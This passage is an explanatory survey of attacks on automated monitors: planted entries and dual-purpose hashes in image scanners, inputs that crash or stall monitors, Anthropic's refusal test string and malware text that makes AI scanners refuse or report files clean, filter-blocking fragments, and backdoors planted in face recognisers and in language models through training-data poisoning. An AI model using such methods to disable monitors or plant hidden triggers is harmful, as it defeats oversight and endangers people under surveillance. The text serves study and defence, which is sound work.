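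The company might not notice the planted entries. On a separate collection of ten million pictures of other places, they raised the average false positive rate from 0.412 to 0.474 per cent with SSCD-Hash, and from 0.218 to 0.267 per cent with PDQ. Hooda and colleagues call this effect minimal, but the relative increases are 15 and 22 per cent. A company that watched its daily totals could perhaps spot the change if all 1,000 entries arrived at once, so a patient insider would add them gradually.

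### Why better matching makes spying easier

A scanner that recognises only perfect copies isn't much use, so its operator will want to raise t until the scanner also catches cropped or recoloured copies. But a higher t also makes each planted entry cover more photographs. In the 12-bit example, one entry covers 13 codes when t is 1, 79 when t is 2 and 299 when t is 3.

Raising the threshold t often helps the insider more than the operator. A lightly edited copy usually has a code close to the original's, so the scanner can find it even with a fairly low threshold. Photographs of a room from many angles have widely scattered codes, so a higher threshold brings many more of them within reach of a planted entry. When Hooda and colleagues raised t in tests on the two rooms, the share of exposed photographs rose faster than the share of edited copies found, most clearly when the editing was moderate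 or heavy.

They then compared the highest threshold that kept the false positive rate tolerable with the much lower one needed to suppress the spying. The figures are approximate.

| Hash and threshold | Lightly edited copies found | Moderately edited copies found | Heavily edited copies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSCD-Hash, 25 of 256 bits may differ | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| SSCD-Hash, 5 bits may differ | 10% | 2% | 0% |
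| PDQ, 81 of 256 bits may differ | 80% | 30% | 15% |
| PDQ, 43 bits may differ | 35% | 15% | 5% |

At high thresholds, the planted entries exposed more than 40 per cent of the photographs. Low thresholds would make SSCD-Hash nearly useless for its official purpose, though PDQ would still find about a third of the lightly edited copies. The rooms suited the attack best, so an operator worried about outdoor landmarks might not have to lower the threshold as far. Hardening the hash could make it more difficult to craft altered pictures for submission, but it wouldn't stop a government that can insert codes directly.

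### The supplier: a hash trained for two jobs

A government that requires companies to scan pictures might also provide the software. Jain and colleagues trained a hash that finds copies of listed pictures as well as an ordinary hash does, and also recognises one chosen person.

To train an ordinary neural hash, developers make two edited versions of the same picture and adjust the network so that it gives them similar lists of numbers. They also adjust it to push the lists for different pictures apart. The supplier adds a second exercise, in which different photographs of the target person count as the same picture. Photographs of other people all count as different pictures, even two of the same person. The network learns both tasks at once by minimising a combined cost:

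L = (1 − w) · L_copy + w · L_target

L_copy is the penalty for mistakes in matching copies, L_target is the penalty for mistakes in the second exercise, and w sets how much the second exercise counts. The trained network gathers the target's photographs into a tight cluster and leaves other people's scattered. If the list has an entry at the centre of that cluster, the scanner will flag most new photographs of the target.

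This is in effect a logic bomb in two parts. The network has learned to respond to one face, but nothing happens until someone adds a matching entry to the list. Jain and colleagues found that a single entry was usually enough. Using pictures of dogs in place of banned ones, they also showed that a supplier could give a banned picture the required code with little visible change.

They trained ten of these hashes, each with 100 photographs of a different targeted person, and compared them with ten ordinary hashes. The table gives the median for each group.

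| Measure | Ordinary hash | Dual-purpose hash |
|---|---|---|
| Edited copies found | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| Reported copies that really were copies | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| Harmless pictures flagged, per million | 2,873 | 2,774 |
| New photographs of the target flagged | 1.2% | 67.2% |

An ordinary test would cover only the first three rows, where the two kinds of hash are practically the same. A general test for face recognition wouldn't help, because the dual-purpose hash matched only 0.5 per cent of new photographs of people who were not the target. The researchers also saw no noticeable difference in the network's internal activity between pictures with and without faces. An auditor who tested photographs of the target would discover the second purpose at once, but would first have to know who the target was.

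The 67 per cent rate varied considerably between targets, and it fell to 35 per cent when the supplier had only 25 photographs to train with. A single hash trained to find all ten people still flagged 51 per cent of their new photographs. Each hash took about 30 hours to train on two graphics processors, so a government with more computing power could probably do better.

The supplier would also get many pictures of the wrong people. The dual-purpose hash flagged about 83 in every million photographs of other people as the target. If one in six of the 4.5 billion daily images showed a face, the hash would wrongly flag roughly 60,000 pictures a day, and the supplier would have to find a handful of real ones among them. An ordinary face matcher could do most of that sorting once the pictures were decrypted, but the people in the wrongly flagged pictures would already have lost their privacy.

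### Would the safeguards have worked?

Apple's threshold of 30 matches would have hindered the insider more than the supplier. If a scanner flags 36 per cent of the photographs of a room, a visitor has to take about 83 there before their account reaches 30 matches. If it flags 67 per cent of the photographs of a person, about 45 are enough, and many people have more than 45 photographs of themselves. Abelson and colleagues also warn that governments could press Apple to lower the threshold, which would weaken this protection.

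A secret second hash is a good defense against an outsider, because there is no particular reason for a picture crafted to match on NeuralHash to match on another hash too. It could also expose a planted entry, because an altered banned picture and a photograph of a hotel room would match only on the first hash. But the second hash might be difficult to keep secret. Apple couldn't hold the banned pictures, so the list-keepers would presumably have needed the second hash to calculate the second set of codes. An insider at a list-keeper might know both hashes, and a supplier who provided both could train the same second purpose into each. Apple also meant to run the second check on its servers after decrypting the low-resolution copies, which would be too late if a spy could already read them there.

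Human review is the best protection for someone an outsider tries to frame, although a flood of flagged pictures can overwhelm it. Apple argued that planted entries would achieve nothing unless somebody also coerced the reviewers, who would otherwise see that the pictures were harmless and report nobody. This is a fair response to the fear of false reports, but it does little to address spying, because the insider and the supplier want the photographs themselves, and a single disloyal reviewer could pass them on.

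Audits of the list would catch Apple adding entries or giving one person's phone a special list. They wouldn't catch an altered picture that the list-keepers had accepted, because it would be a genuine entry. Even an auditor who could see the pictures behind the codes would have to recognise alterations too small to notice, which Hooda and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem. To find a supplier's second purpose, an auditor would have to test the hash itself, for example by running it on photographs of thousands of likely targets, such as journalists and politicians, and checking whether any one person's pictures get unusually similar codes. This would miss any target whose photographs weren't in the auditor's collection. Neither audit works against an outsider, who doesn't change the list or the hash.

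Requiring two independent list-keepers stops a government that controls only one of them from inserting bare codes. Altered pictures are harder to block because an attacker can submit them to both. The supplier needs both keepers to accept only one such picture, whereas the insider in Hooda and colleagues' tests would need them to accept a thousand. Governments can also cooperate, and Abelson and colleagues ask what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted a list together. The rule doesn't stop the outsider, because a crafted picture matches an entry that both keepers were right to approve.

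## Can one piece of data stop an automated monitor?

The insider and the supplier need the scanner to keep working because they want the pictures it flags, but other attackers want it to stop. An attack on availability prevents a monitor from reaching a verdict on an item, or delays the verdict until it is too late to use. Sometimes a single file or message can be enough to do this.

A single piece of data can stop an automated monitor in four main ways. A malformed file can crash the software around the model. A crafted input can make the model do far more computation than usual, so it falls behind. Text on a forbidden subject can make a language model refuse to examine the document that contains it. A few added words can make a filter block nearly all messages, including harmless ones, which pressures its operator to turn it off.

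### A photograph that crashes the program

Before a classifier processes a picture, ordinary software has to open the file, decode it and set aside memory for it. In *Summoning Demons* (about 2016), Stevens, Suciu and colleagues looked for bugs in this kind of software. Their main targets were OpenCV, a widely used computer vision library, and Malheur, a tool that groups malware samples that behave alike. They used fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of slightly altered files and records which ones crash it.

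The team found 3,197 images that crashed OpenCV. In a real surveillance system, somebody would then have to restart the program by hand. A simple check, which tried to open each image with a different library first, caught all but seven of them. (That is 0.22 per cent, though the paper prints 0.0022.)

Fuzzing tools normally detect only crashes, so the researchers added a line that crashed OpenCV's face detection program whenever it found no face. The tool could then search for missed faces as if they were crashes. After trying 10.1 million altered versions of one portrait, the tool produced a photograph that Google Photos displayed normally but OpenCV decoded wrongly, so the program found no face. The simple check doesn't catch this picture, because the file is a valid JPEG.

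This attack exploits a bug that keeps the model from receiving the face properly, so retraining the model wouldn't help, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about it. With a patterned shirt, the software works as its developers intended, but the model misjudges the picture. A programmer can remove a bug for good by correcting the code, but nobody knows how to do that for adversarial examples like the shirt.

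A bug can also affect data that the attacker never touched. Malheur uses the libarchive library to open compressed files, and Stevens and colleagues found exploitable flaws in both. A corrupt archive could overwrite the part of memory where Malheur keeps its measurements of other samples, so one file could make it put other people's samples in the wrong clusters. The demonstration worked only with a standard memory protection switched off, so a real attacker would also need a way around that protection. The team found seven bugs in all and could exploit six. They ask who should fix bugs like the one in libarchive, since Malheur's maintainers hadn't written the library but their program depended on it.

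### Inputs that soak up time

A sponge example is an input crafted to make a model use as much time or energy as possible. Shumailov and colleagues introduced the idea in 2020. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), sponge examples work because a neural network can need very different amounts of computation to process two inputs of the same size.

Many artificial neurons output zero whenever the sum of their inputs is negative, and some hardware saves time and energy by skipping multiplications by zero. A sponge picture reduces that saving by making as many neurons as possible output something other than zero. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) describes two established ways to find such a picture. An attacker with access to the model can follow the gradient, and an attacker without it can breed better and better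 images from random ones. The paper also derives simpler attacks that work about as well and take a fraction of the computing time.

A sponge picture can do only limited damage, because the most it can do is stop the hardware from saving work by skipping multiplications. If the hardware normally skips 60 per cent of them, the worst possible picture makes it do 2.5 times as many as usual. The limit is much higher for language models, which process text in small units called tokens, because a short input can break into an unusually large number of tokens or lead to a very long output.

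*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) reports that the original attacks raised time and energy use about 30-fold on language models whose internals the attackers knew. In a black-box test on a commercial translation service, one input raised the response time from about a millisecond to several seconds.

A few inputs that are slow to process could hold up a busy monitor. Suppose it takes one millisecond to process a message and receives 800 messages a second. If one message in 1,000 takes three seconds, the average rises to about four milliseconds. The monitor can then handle only 250 messages a second, and nearly two million are waiting after an hour.

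An attacker can also cause the slowdown during training. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) showed that an attacker who controls only a few of a model's training updates can make it slower on every input, almost cancelling the benefit of specialized hardware. They found that cleaning the model afterwards may cost more than most users can afford.

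A cruder method is to send the monitor too much text. ESET's *GuardBreaker* mentions a malicious code package that repeated one flattering phrase tens of thousands of times before the harmful code. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the attacker apparently hoped the repeated phrase would reach that limit before the model got to the harmful code.

### The test string that stopped Claude

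Anthropic runs classifiers that monitor replies from its language model, Claude, as Claude produces them. If they detect a breach of Anthropic's policies, they cut the reply off. The developer's program receives "refusal" as the reason for the stop, with no message to show the user. Anthropic told developers that their programs must then remove or change the refused part of the conversation, or the refusals would continue.

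Developers needed a way to test how their programs handled a refusal without writing something that broke the rules. Anthropic therefore published a test string, a long and otherwise meaningless run of characters that always caused a refusal. But the string also worked in text that Claude read while doing a task. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that anyone who could get the string into a web page, a support ticket or a shared chat could stop a program that passed this text to Claude. If the program saved the conversation and resent it with each new request, a single copy would block all later requests too.

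*The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026), written by an AI agent built on Claude, describes one such attack on the agent itself. Someone put the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page, with a comment about testing the "claude killswitch". Every time the agent's scheduled task fetched the page, the session ended without an error message, as it might after a timeout or an ordinary bug. Finding the cause took twelve hours. Removing the Wikipedia work from the agent's tasks didn't help, probably because the string was already in its stored history.

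Other people used the string to block Claude. The blogger Aphyr added it to every page of a personal site, hoping to reduce spam written by language models. This did not always work, because Claude often used a stored copy of a page instead of fetching it again, and the string took effect only in certain formatting.

The agent's account compares the string to the EICAR test file, a harmless file that antivirus programs flag by agreement so that users can test their scanners without real malware. Both are public and trigger a known response. However, people normally run EICAR on their own machines, while a stranger can leave the refusal string for someone else's program to find. A scanner that finds EICAR raises an alarm, whereas Claude stopped working and left the rest of the document unexamined. A file also counts as EICAR only if it contains practically nothing but the test string, so a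 compliant scanner need not react to a copy in the middle of a long report.

The worst outcome for a monitor is a check that stops early but appears complete. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* describes an automated assessment in which a language model reads a document and decides which checks to run. If the document's footer contains the string, the model stops before choosing any checks. The log may then show a run that began, ended and found no problems. Frichette points out that customers of a shared service could put the string in their own sessions to stop a program that enforces the rules.

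Frichette also lists a report of malware using the technique, but gives no evidence of how well it worked. By May 2026, Anthropic had stopped the string from causing the refusal.

### Malware that asks to be refused

Removing the test string wouldn't prevent all refusals, because Claude and other models are supposed to refuse some requests. A malware author can put a fake request for something dangerous in the file. Olejnik considers this less predictable than the test string, since the result depends on the model's policies and the surrounding text.

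In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026) analysed a sample from Shai-Hulud, a family of malware that spreads through the code packages developers download. Many companies now have a language model examine such packages first. The sample began with text about classified weapons documents, followed by the disguised malicious code.

Cohen gave the same file to several models. Claude's safety filter blocked the analysis however Cohen submitted the file. Gemini's chatbot identified the malware, but a filter blocked Gemini's answer when a program sent the request. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a copy of Qwen running on a local computer read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the malware. In the blocked cases, the model had often begun to describe the suspicious code before the filter deleted its answer, so the detection was working. One file can't show how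 often the trick succeeds, and Cohen expects the results to change as companies adjust their filters.

Researchers at the security firm Socket found a similar trick in other packages from the same campaign. According to SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions*, the planted text was a request for help with biological and nuclear weapons, probably meant to make the model refuse. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* describes planted instructions to report the package as clean. A scanner has to withstand both attacks, but only the second depends on deceiving the model.

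By September, UAC-0099, a hacking group aligned with Russia, had used the method in an attack on a target in Ukraine, according to ESET. The group put a request for guidance on building a nuclear weapon in a script comment, which has no effect when the script runs. ESET's report does not establish that this fooled any scanner.

The broadest test so far suggests that such tricks fail more often than they work. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, studied 84 malware samples, collected between January 2025 and July 2026, that contained text aimed at AI analysis. The best techniques influenced the result in the attacker's favour in about 35 per cent of test runs, which included attempts to get a clean verdict and attempts to cause a refusal. Because adding a comment takes almost no effort, a technique that works about a third of the time is still worthwhile for an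 attacker.

The text also has to be readable, so other software can search for it. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the researchers' view that this is "not a magical bypass against static detection", where static detection means checking a file without running it. Cohen's sample could be detected without any AI because the package ran a script as soon as someone installed it, although it was supposed to contain only type definitions, which describe data and do nothing.

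Another remedy is to loosen the filters. Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* argues that each organisation should be able to choose its own safety rules, so that an attacker can't use somebody else's to derail an investigation. Cohen's results partly support this, because the models that weren't blocked by a filter completed the task. But a model that discusses malware freely with defenders will also discuss it freely with people who write malware, unless the supplier can tell the two groups apart.

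### A filter that blocks everything

A refusal stops the monitor from judging an item at all. An attacker can also leave a filter running and make it judge harmless items to be dangerous. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this on safeguards, the models that screen requests to a chatbot. (They are not the team behind the 2017 logic bomb paper.)

The attack targets the prompt template, the fixed text that an application adds to whatever the user types. The attacker wants to alter the template so that the safeguard blocks every harmless request. A program starts with an openly dangerous sentence that the safeguard already blocks, then replaces and deletes words. It keeps the versions that still cause blocks, favouring those that are short and no longer resemble the original. The result is typically a fragment of 30 or 40 characters that looks like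 nonsense.

The table shows the share of harmless requests that the safeguards then blocked.

| Safeguard | Attacker's knowledge | Fragment at the end | Fragment in a random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | White-box | 96.3% | 53.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | White-box | 97.2% | 79.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | White-box | 98.8% | 83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Black-box | 85.1% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Black-box | 52.7% | 15.5% |
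| GPT-4o | Black-box | 15.5% | 12.0% |

Each new version of Llama Guard, Meta's family of open safeguards, was easier to attack than the one before. Its developers may have focused on catching dangerous requests and paid less attention to false positives. Short requests were the easiest to block, presumably because the adversarial fragment made up more of the text.

Fragments made for Llama Guard 3 also worked on 65.8 per cent of requests to Llama Guard 2, but on only 0.7 per cent of requests to GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning step by step protects the stronger model, which is doubtful, since GPT-4o isn't usually classed as a reasoning model. They also tested two existing defences, but at least 40 per cent of the attacks still worked. The defences also ruined the safeguard for normal use, because it then caught fewer than 30 per cent of dangerous requests and blocked more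 than 10 per cent of harmless ones.

All these models are now old. A more basic limit is that the attacker has to change the template first, for example by hacking the user's computer or tricking the user into downloading a doctored copy. Someone with that much access could break the application instead, though a strange fragment in a settings file is harder to notice than a program that won't start.

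A company that screens its staff's e-mail could have a similar weakness. If it adds the same footer to every message before the filter reads it, a single change to the footer might get every message flagged. Human reviewers would then have to check the flagged messages, and a flood of false alarms can overwhelm them, as it can with an image scanner.

### Handling a missing verdict

A time limit on each message can keep sponge examples from overwhelming a monitor. In the example of the monitor that receives 800 messages a second, a limit of 100 milliseconds would bring the average processing time down to 1.1 milliseconds, and the monitor would keep up, but 2,880 messages an hour would be left without a verdict. If the monitor let these through, every sponge example would also evade it. Size limits have the same drawback, because an attacker can pad a file so that the harmful part comes after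 the point where the monitor stops reading.

Checking each upload in its own process, with its own memory, limits the damage from a crash. Suppose a program checks 500 uploads in one batch and the 37th makes it crash. Without isolation, 464 uploads get no verdict. With isolation, only the 37th gets none, and it can't overwrite the data of the others. Isolation also helps with language models. Olejnik recommends keeping items separate so that one refusal can't suppress a whole batch, and the agent's account of the Wikipedia attack suggests fetching pages in a different process from the one that runs the model. A filter can also remove a known test string before the model reads it, but no list can cover every possible way to ask about a weapon.

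None of this helps if the system treats a missing verdict as approval. Cohen, Olejnik and Zscaler all say to count a refusal or a stop as an incomplete check. The log needs separate entries for "nothing found" and "not checked". An operator can then compare the number of items received with the number of verdicts and investigate any gap. An item without a verdict goes to a different kind of check, such as a fixed set of rules or a sandbox (a sealed-off computer where a suspicious program can run safely), and to a person if that check also fails.

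Cohen adds that text designed to manipulate a scanner is itself a warning sign. That is sensible for a code package, which has little reason to contain a request for nuclear secrets. But treating such text as proof of guilt everywhere would be unfair, since Aphyr's harmless blog posts contained the refusal string.

The operator needs a different test for a filter that wrongly blocks many messages, because every item still gets a verdict. The operator can regularly send a few harmless messages of its own through the whole system. If the filter blocks them, the operator can resend them without the template or footer. If they then get through, the added text is the likely cause.

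It is harder to decide what to do with an item while it waits. If the system lets it through, an attacker who can stop the check can get anything past it. If the system holds it back, the attacker can delay other people's material by slipping a refusal request into a document they share. An e-mail service can hold a suspicious attachment for an hour without much harm, but the police can't detain everyone who walks past a camera while its software restarts. The best they can do is keep the footage and search it later, when the person may have left the area.

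## How is a hidden trigger planted in a classifier?

Most of the attacks described so far exploit an accidental weakness, but an attacker has to plant a backdoor before the operator starts using the model. This requires access to the training data or the model itself, but the trigger can then be an ordinary object, such as a pair of sunglasses from a shop, and the wearer doesn't have to compute or print anything.

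### Two rules in one model

Suppose a company trains a face recogniser to tell its employees apart. An attacker wants it to mistake anyone in one style of green sunglasses for Alice, whose face opens every door. The attacker slips photographs of various people in those sunglasses into the training data, all labelled "Alice". The developer then trains the model in the usual way, by adjusting its weights θ to make the total cost as low as possible. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write that total as two sums:

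[ℓ(θ, x₁, y₁) + … + ℓ(θ, xₙ, yₙ)] + [ℓ(θ, x′₁, t) + … + ℓ(θ, x′ₘ, t)]

The first sum covers the n clean photographs, each with its correct name y. The second covers the m poisoned ones, which all have the target name t (here, Alice). The function ℓ is the penalty for a poor answer. If a model used only faces, the first sum would be low and the second high. To keep both sums low, the model has to classify by face unless the sunglasses are present, and answer "Alice" if they are. The model learns this second rule without anyone writing it down, because the sunglasses are the one thing the poisoned photographs have in common.

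In a simplified model, the score for "Alice" is a(x) + v·g(x), where a(x) measures how much the face resembles Alice's, g(x) is 1 if the sunglasses are in the picture and 0 otherwise, and v is a weight that the model learns. Bob's face might score 8 for "Bob" and 1 for "Alice". If training raises v to 10, Bob in the sunglasses scores 11 for "Alice" and the door opens. Without the sunglasses, g(x) is 0 and the model recognises Bob correctly, so tests that don't include them miss the trigger.

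In a clean test g is 0 in every picture, so the model's accuracy is the same whether v is 0 or 10. If 3 of 10,000 test photographs did show the sunglasses, the backdoor would lower accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points, which a tester would attribute to chance. But a real network has no separate weight for sunglasses. It spreads the second rule over weights that also help it recognise faces, so learning one rule can damage the other.

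### Seven objects on ten faces

Wenger and colleagues tested whether real objects work as triggers by photographing ten volunteers with and without seven cheap objects. They took 3,205 photographs, indoors and outdoors, and used them to train three common networks, poisoning a quarter of the training data. They made each volunteer the target in turn and averaged the results.

The table gives results for four of the objects. The first figure in each cell is the share of photographs with the object that the model assigned to the target, and the second is its accuracy on ordinary photographs. A clean model would pick the target about 10 per cent of the time.

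| Trigger | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 94% / 99% |
| Bandana | 98% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 98% / 94% |
| White tape | 98% / 98% | 95% / 97% | 81% / 94% |
| Earrings | 69% / 92% | 58% / 89% | 85% / 63% |

Sunglasses worked almost perfectly as a trigger and barely affected ordinary recognition. Earrings worked less well and lowered the models' accuracy on pictures without the trigger, enough that a buyer would probably have rejected the DenseNet version for that alone. Wenger and colleagues found that the networks rely mostly on the centre of the face and little on its edge. They also found that an attacker can add the object to the training pictures by computer, and the finished model will still respond to a person wearing a real one.

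It is less clear how closely the object has to match the one used in training. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, illustrate their attack with ordinary reading glasses and say that a different pair does not set it off. *Trembling triggers* (2020) points out that earlier face recognition tests kept the trigger identical between training and use. The practical danger depends on how much change the backdoor tolerates, since a street camera captures the object at varying sizes and angles.

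Some newer triggers are parts of a person's appearance. *FIDA* (2026) uses make-up or the shape of the eyebrows, which attract less suspicion than a sticker. According to the paper, such features should survive being filmed, but this "does not by itself establish robustness" outside controlled conditions.

The volunteers' experiment also differs from police face recognition in a more basic way, because its models chose among ten names fixed during training, while a police system compares templates with a watchlist that may change every day. *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* notes that practical systems usually work with changing lists, but most earlier research attacked models with fixed ones. The 100 per cent result for sunglasses is therefore good evidence that a network can learn a hidden trigger from real objects, but it does not estimate how often the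 attack would succeed against a police street camera.

### The logic bomb of 2017

In the study that applied the term "logic bomb" to machine learning, Zhang and colleagues edited a finished component directly, without using poisoned photographs. Their main target was a system that distinguishes malignant from benign skin lesions. It was built on Inception.v3, a feature extractor that turns pictures into lists of numbers. Before the attack, the system was right 80.4 per cent of the time.

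The attackers picked one patient with a malignant lesion and tried to make the system classify it as benign. For each weight in the extractor, their program calculated how strongly a small change would push that patient's result towards "benign". It also considered the weight's size, because weights near zero tend to matter little for other pictures. It then changed the weights that would affect this patient's result most and other patients' results least, and repeated the process. The attackers didn't know the developer's classifier, so they used a simple substitute trained on half of the developer's pictures.

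According to the paper's summary, the attack changed 3.3 in every 1,000 weights, each by less than 0.001. The system misdiagnosed every chosen victim, and its results on other cases differed by less than 2.5 per cent.

The detailed results don't quite match that summary. In the most successful setting, the attack changed only 0.34 weights in 1,000, so the summary's 3.3 may have a misplaced decimal point. The system's answer changed for 3.26 per cent of other cases, or about 19 of the 585 lesions in the test. Elsewhere the paper reports 80 per cent success when each change could be as large as 0.002, which is hard to reconcile with complete success below 0.001. The bomb was certainly small and usually worked, but the summary's exact figures may be unreliable.

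A developer would have trouble noticing the 19 changed answers without the genuine extractor for comparison. Zhang and colleagues point out that training the same network twice also produces slightly different answers. Retraining the whole system on the developer's own pictures did not reliably remove the bomb, and the success rates above were measured after such retraining.

The second target predicted a patient's next diagnosis from hospital records. Its feature extractor held a list of 100 numbers for each of 2,761 medical events, such as a prescription or a laboratory test. The attackers altered the lists for 20 events. With very small changes, they fooled the system about three times in four and affected fewer than 1 per cent of other patients. With larger changes, they always succeeded. They needed about 22 per cent of the training records to succeed about 80 per cent of the time.

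Zhang and colleagues attribute these results to the capacity of modern models. A network with millions of weights can memorise one exceptional case without changing its general behaviour. That should apply to a face matcher as much as to a skin cancer test, and face matchers also depend on feature extractors that a developer may have downloaded. But both systems in the study were medical, and each bomb was tied to one patient's record or picture. The results may not carry over to surveillance, where a camera takes a new picture every time somebody walks past.

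### From one photograph to one person

A year later, members of the same team applied the attack to face verification. In *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tampered with an extractor trained on 2,622 people, then used it to build a system for 500 people. This time the attackers had none of the developer's data. They needed only the photograph that would cause the error and one of the person they wanted to impersonate.

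The system accepted 97 per cent of the chosen photographs as the wrong person, and its accuracy on other pictures changed by only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. The bomb also went off when noise or blur slightly altered the chosen photograph. However, this test used only variations on a single photograph, so it doesn't show whether new pictures of the same face would set off the bomb.

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, notes that an adversarial example can achieve a comparable effect on a single chosen input. That is a fair objection to using a logic bomb against an image scanner, where the attacker already controls every pixel. Against a camera, the logic bomb has the advantage that nobody needs to alter the picture.

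Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, came much closer to what someone attacking a surveillance system would want. They made a face recogniser fail on chosen people in any natural photograph. The person's own face is the trigger, so the person needs no glasses, make-up or other addition. They edited only the last layer of FaceNet, using a simple calculation based on some photographs of the target, without further training.

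When the team hid ten celebrities one at a time, the edited model failed to match two photographs of the hidden celebrity 97.02 to 98.31 per cent of the time. Hiding all ten in one model reduced the attack's success rate for each by at most 1.01 percentage points. In most tests, accuracy for everyone else fell by less than 0.05 per cent. The team also edited a model to treat two people as one, and it matched photographs of Morgan Freeman with photographs of Scarlett Johansson 98.47 per cent of the time.

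Someone hidden in this way could walk past a camera set up to find them without being recognised, and the system could not link images of them from different street corners. Testing with British Transport Police's "blue watchlist" of staff wouldn't expose the problem, because the system would still recognise the staff, so the test would have to include the hidden person. These results come from photographs of celebrities, though, and moving people under street lighting might produce different rates.

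### One bad model in a chain

A surveillance system contains several models, and a backdoor in one might not affect the final match. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested this for the French company Thales and the research institute Inria. They built 20 versions of a complete face recognition system, each with a face detector, a check against printed or replayed faces, and a feature extractor. They tried 15 attack scenarios and found that one backdoored model could compromise the whole system.

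Le Roux and colleagues' main attack needs an accomplice, who registers with the system while wearing the trigger, such as a patch or a pair of glasses. Later, anyone who wears the same trigger matches the accomplice's entry, because the backdoored feature extractor places the templates of all trigger wearers close together in a reserved region. An earlier attack of this kind required control over the training method as well as the data, but this one requires only poisoned data.

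An attacker can also plant the trigger in the detector, which doesn't identify anyone. It marks the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth, and other software uses these marks to turn the face upright. The researchers trained a detector to rotate the marks by 30 degrees when the trigger was present. The feature extractor then received a crooked face, and two crooked faces could match even if they belonged to different people. An operator who inspected only the feature extractor would miss the tampering.

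Because the attack relies on an accomplice, it suits a locked door better than a police watchlist. A wanted person doesn't usually choose the photograph on the list, and the police are unlikely to pick one that shows the trigger. The reserved region might still help such a person to hide, because wearing the trigger should move their template away from the one made from their police photograph. Le Roux and colleagues did not test this. Their work is closer to a real system than most earlier studies, but they added the triggers to existing pictures by computer and did not test triggers photographed by a camera.

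### Four ways in

An attacker who poisons training data needs the least knowledge of the model. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew neither the network nor the rest of the data, and argued that one dishonest member of the team that collects and labels photographs would be enough. A developer who later trains a new network on the same photographs may give it the same backdoor. But the attacker can't control exactly what the model learns, and an investigator might find the mislabelled photographs, which remain in the collection.

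A doctored component gives the attacker more control. Developers who reuse a pre-trained network often replace its final layers but keep the feature extractor, along with any backdoor in it. Zehavi and colleagues describe a variant in which an attacker downloads a public model, edits the last layer and uploads the result as an improved version. The edit wouldn't look strange, because developers often adjust only the last layer themselves. An operator who can identify a genuine copy can replace the doctored component with it.

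An update can bring the same component into a system that has already passed its tests. Both Lehigh University studies, the logic-bomb paper and its sequel, warn that suppliers often release new versions of pre-trained components as they get more data. Retraining and checking a whole system takes time, so developers are tempted to install the new version without much inspection. An accuracy test run before the update cannot detect a backdoor that arrived with it. The National Physical Laboratory's results for Corsight Apollo 4, for example, apply only to the version it tested.

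An insider, who need not work for the surveillance operator, can use any of these routes. Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Correction*, point out that many developers train their models on other companies' cloud services because of the computing cost. The attacker may also be the person who assembles the data. As the dual-purpose image hash showed, a supplier who trains the complete model has the most freedom, because nobody else sees what went into it.

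### How much poison is enough?

Wenger and colleagues had to poison 15 to 25 per cent of their training data, while Chen and colleagues needed only about 50 poisoned pictures among 600,000, or 0.008 per cent, to succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. The absolute numbers are much closer, because Wenger's team trained on only about 430 clean photographs and so needed roughly 75 to 145 poisoned ones. The triggers and networks differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

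*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) directly tests whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for language models, which can also serve as text monitors. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text, which was generally longer for larger models. Each poisoned document taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

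The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training text for a model with 13 billion weights, compared with 0.0035 per cent for one with 600 million. Success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned a later stage of training, in which a model learns to refuse harmful requests.

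The sunglasses formula suggests one reason. A clean example has g = 0, so training on it doesn't change v, however many clean examples there are. In a real network the two rules share weights, and clean training does have some effect. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened.

That matters because developers put a language model through several more stages of training before they release it. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), by a different team from the logic-bomb study, had already tested how well poison survives two of these stages. At 0.1 per cent of the initial training text, three of four attacks survived, and the exception was a backdoor meant to make the model obey harmful requests. The gibberish attack survived even at 0.001 per cent.

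In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues took on the harder task of making the finished model, working as an agent on a user's computer, run one particular command whenever the trigger appeared. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of text, then put them through three more stages of training, all clean.

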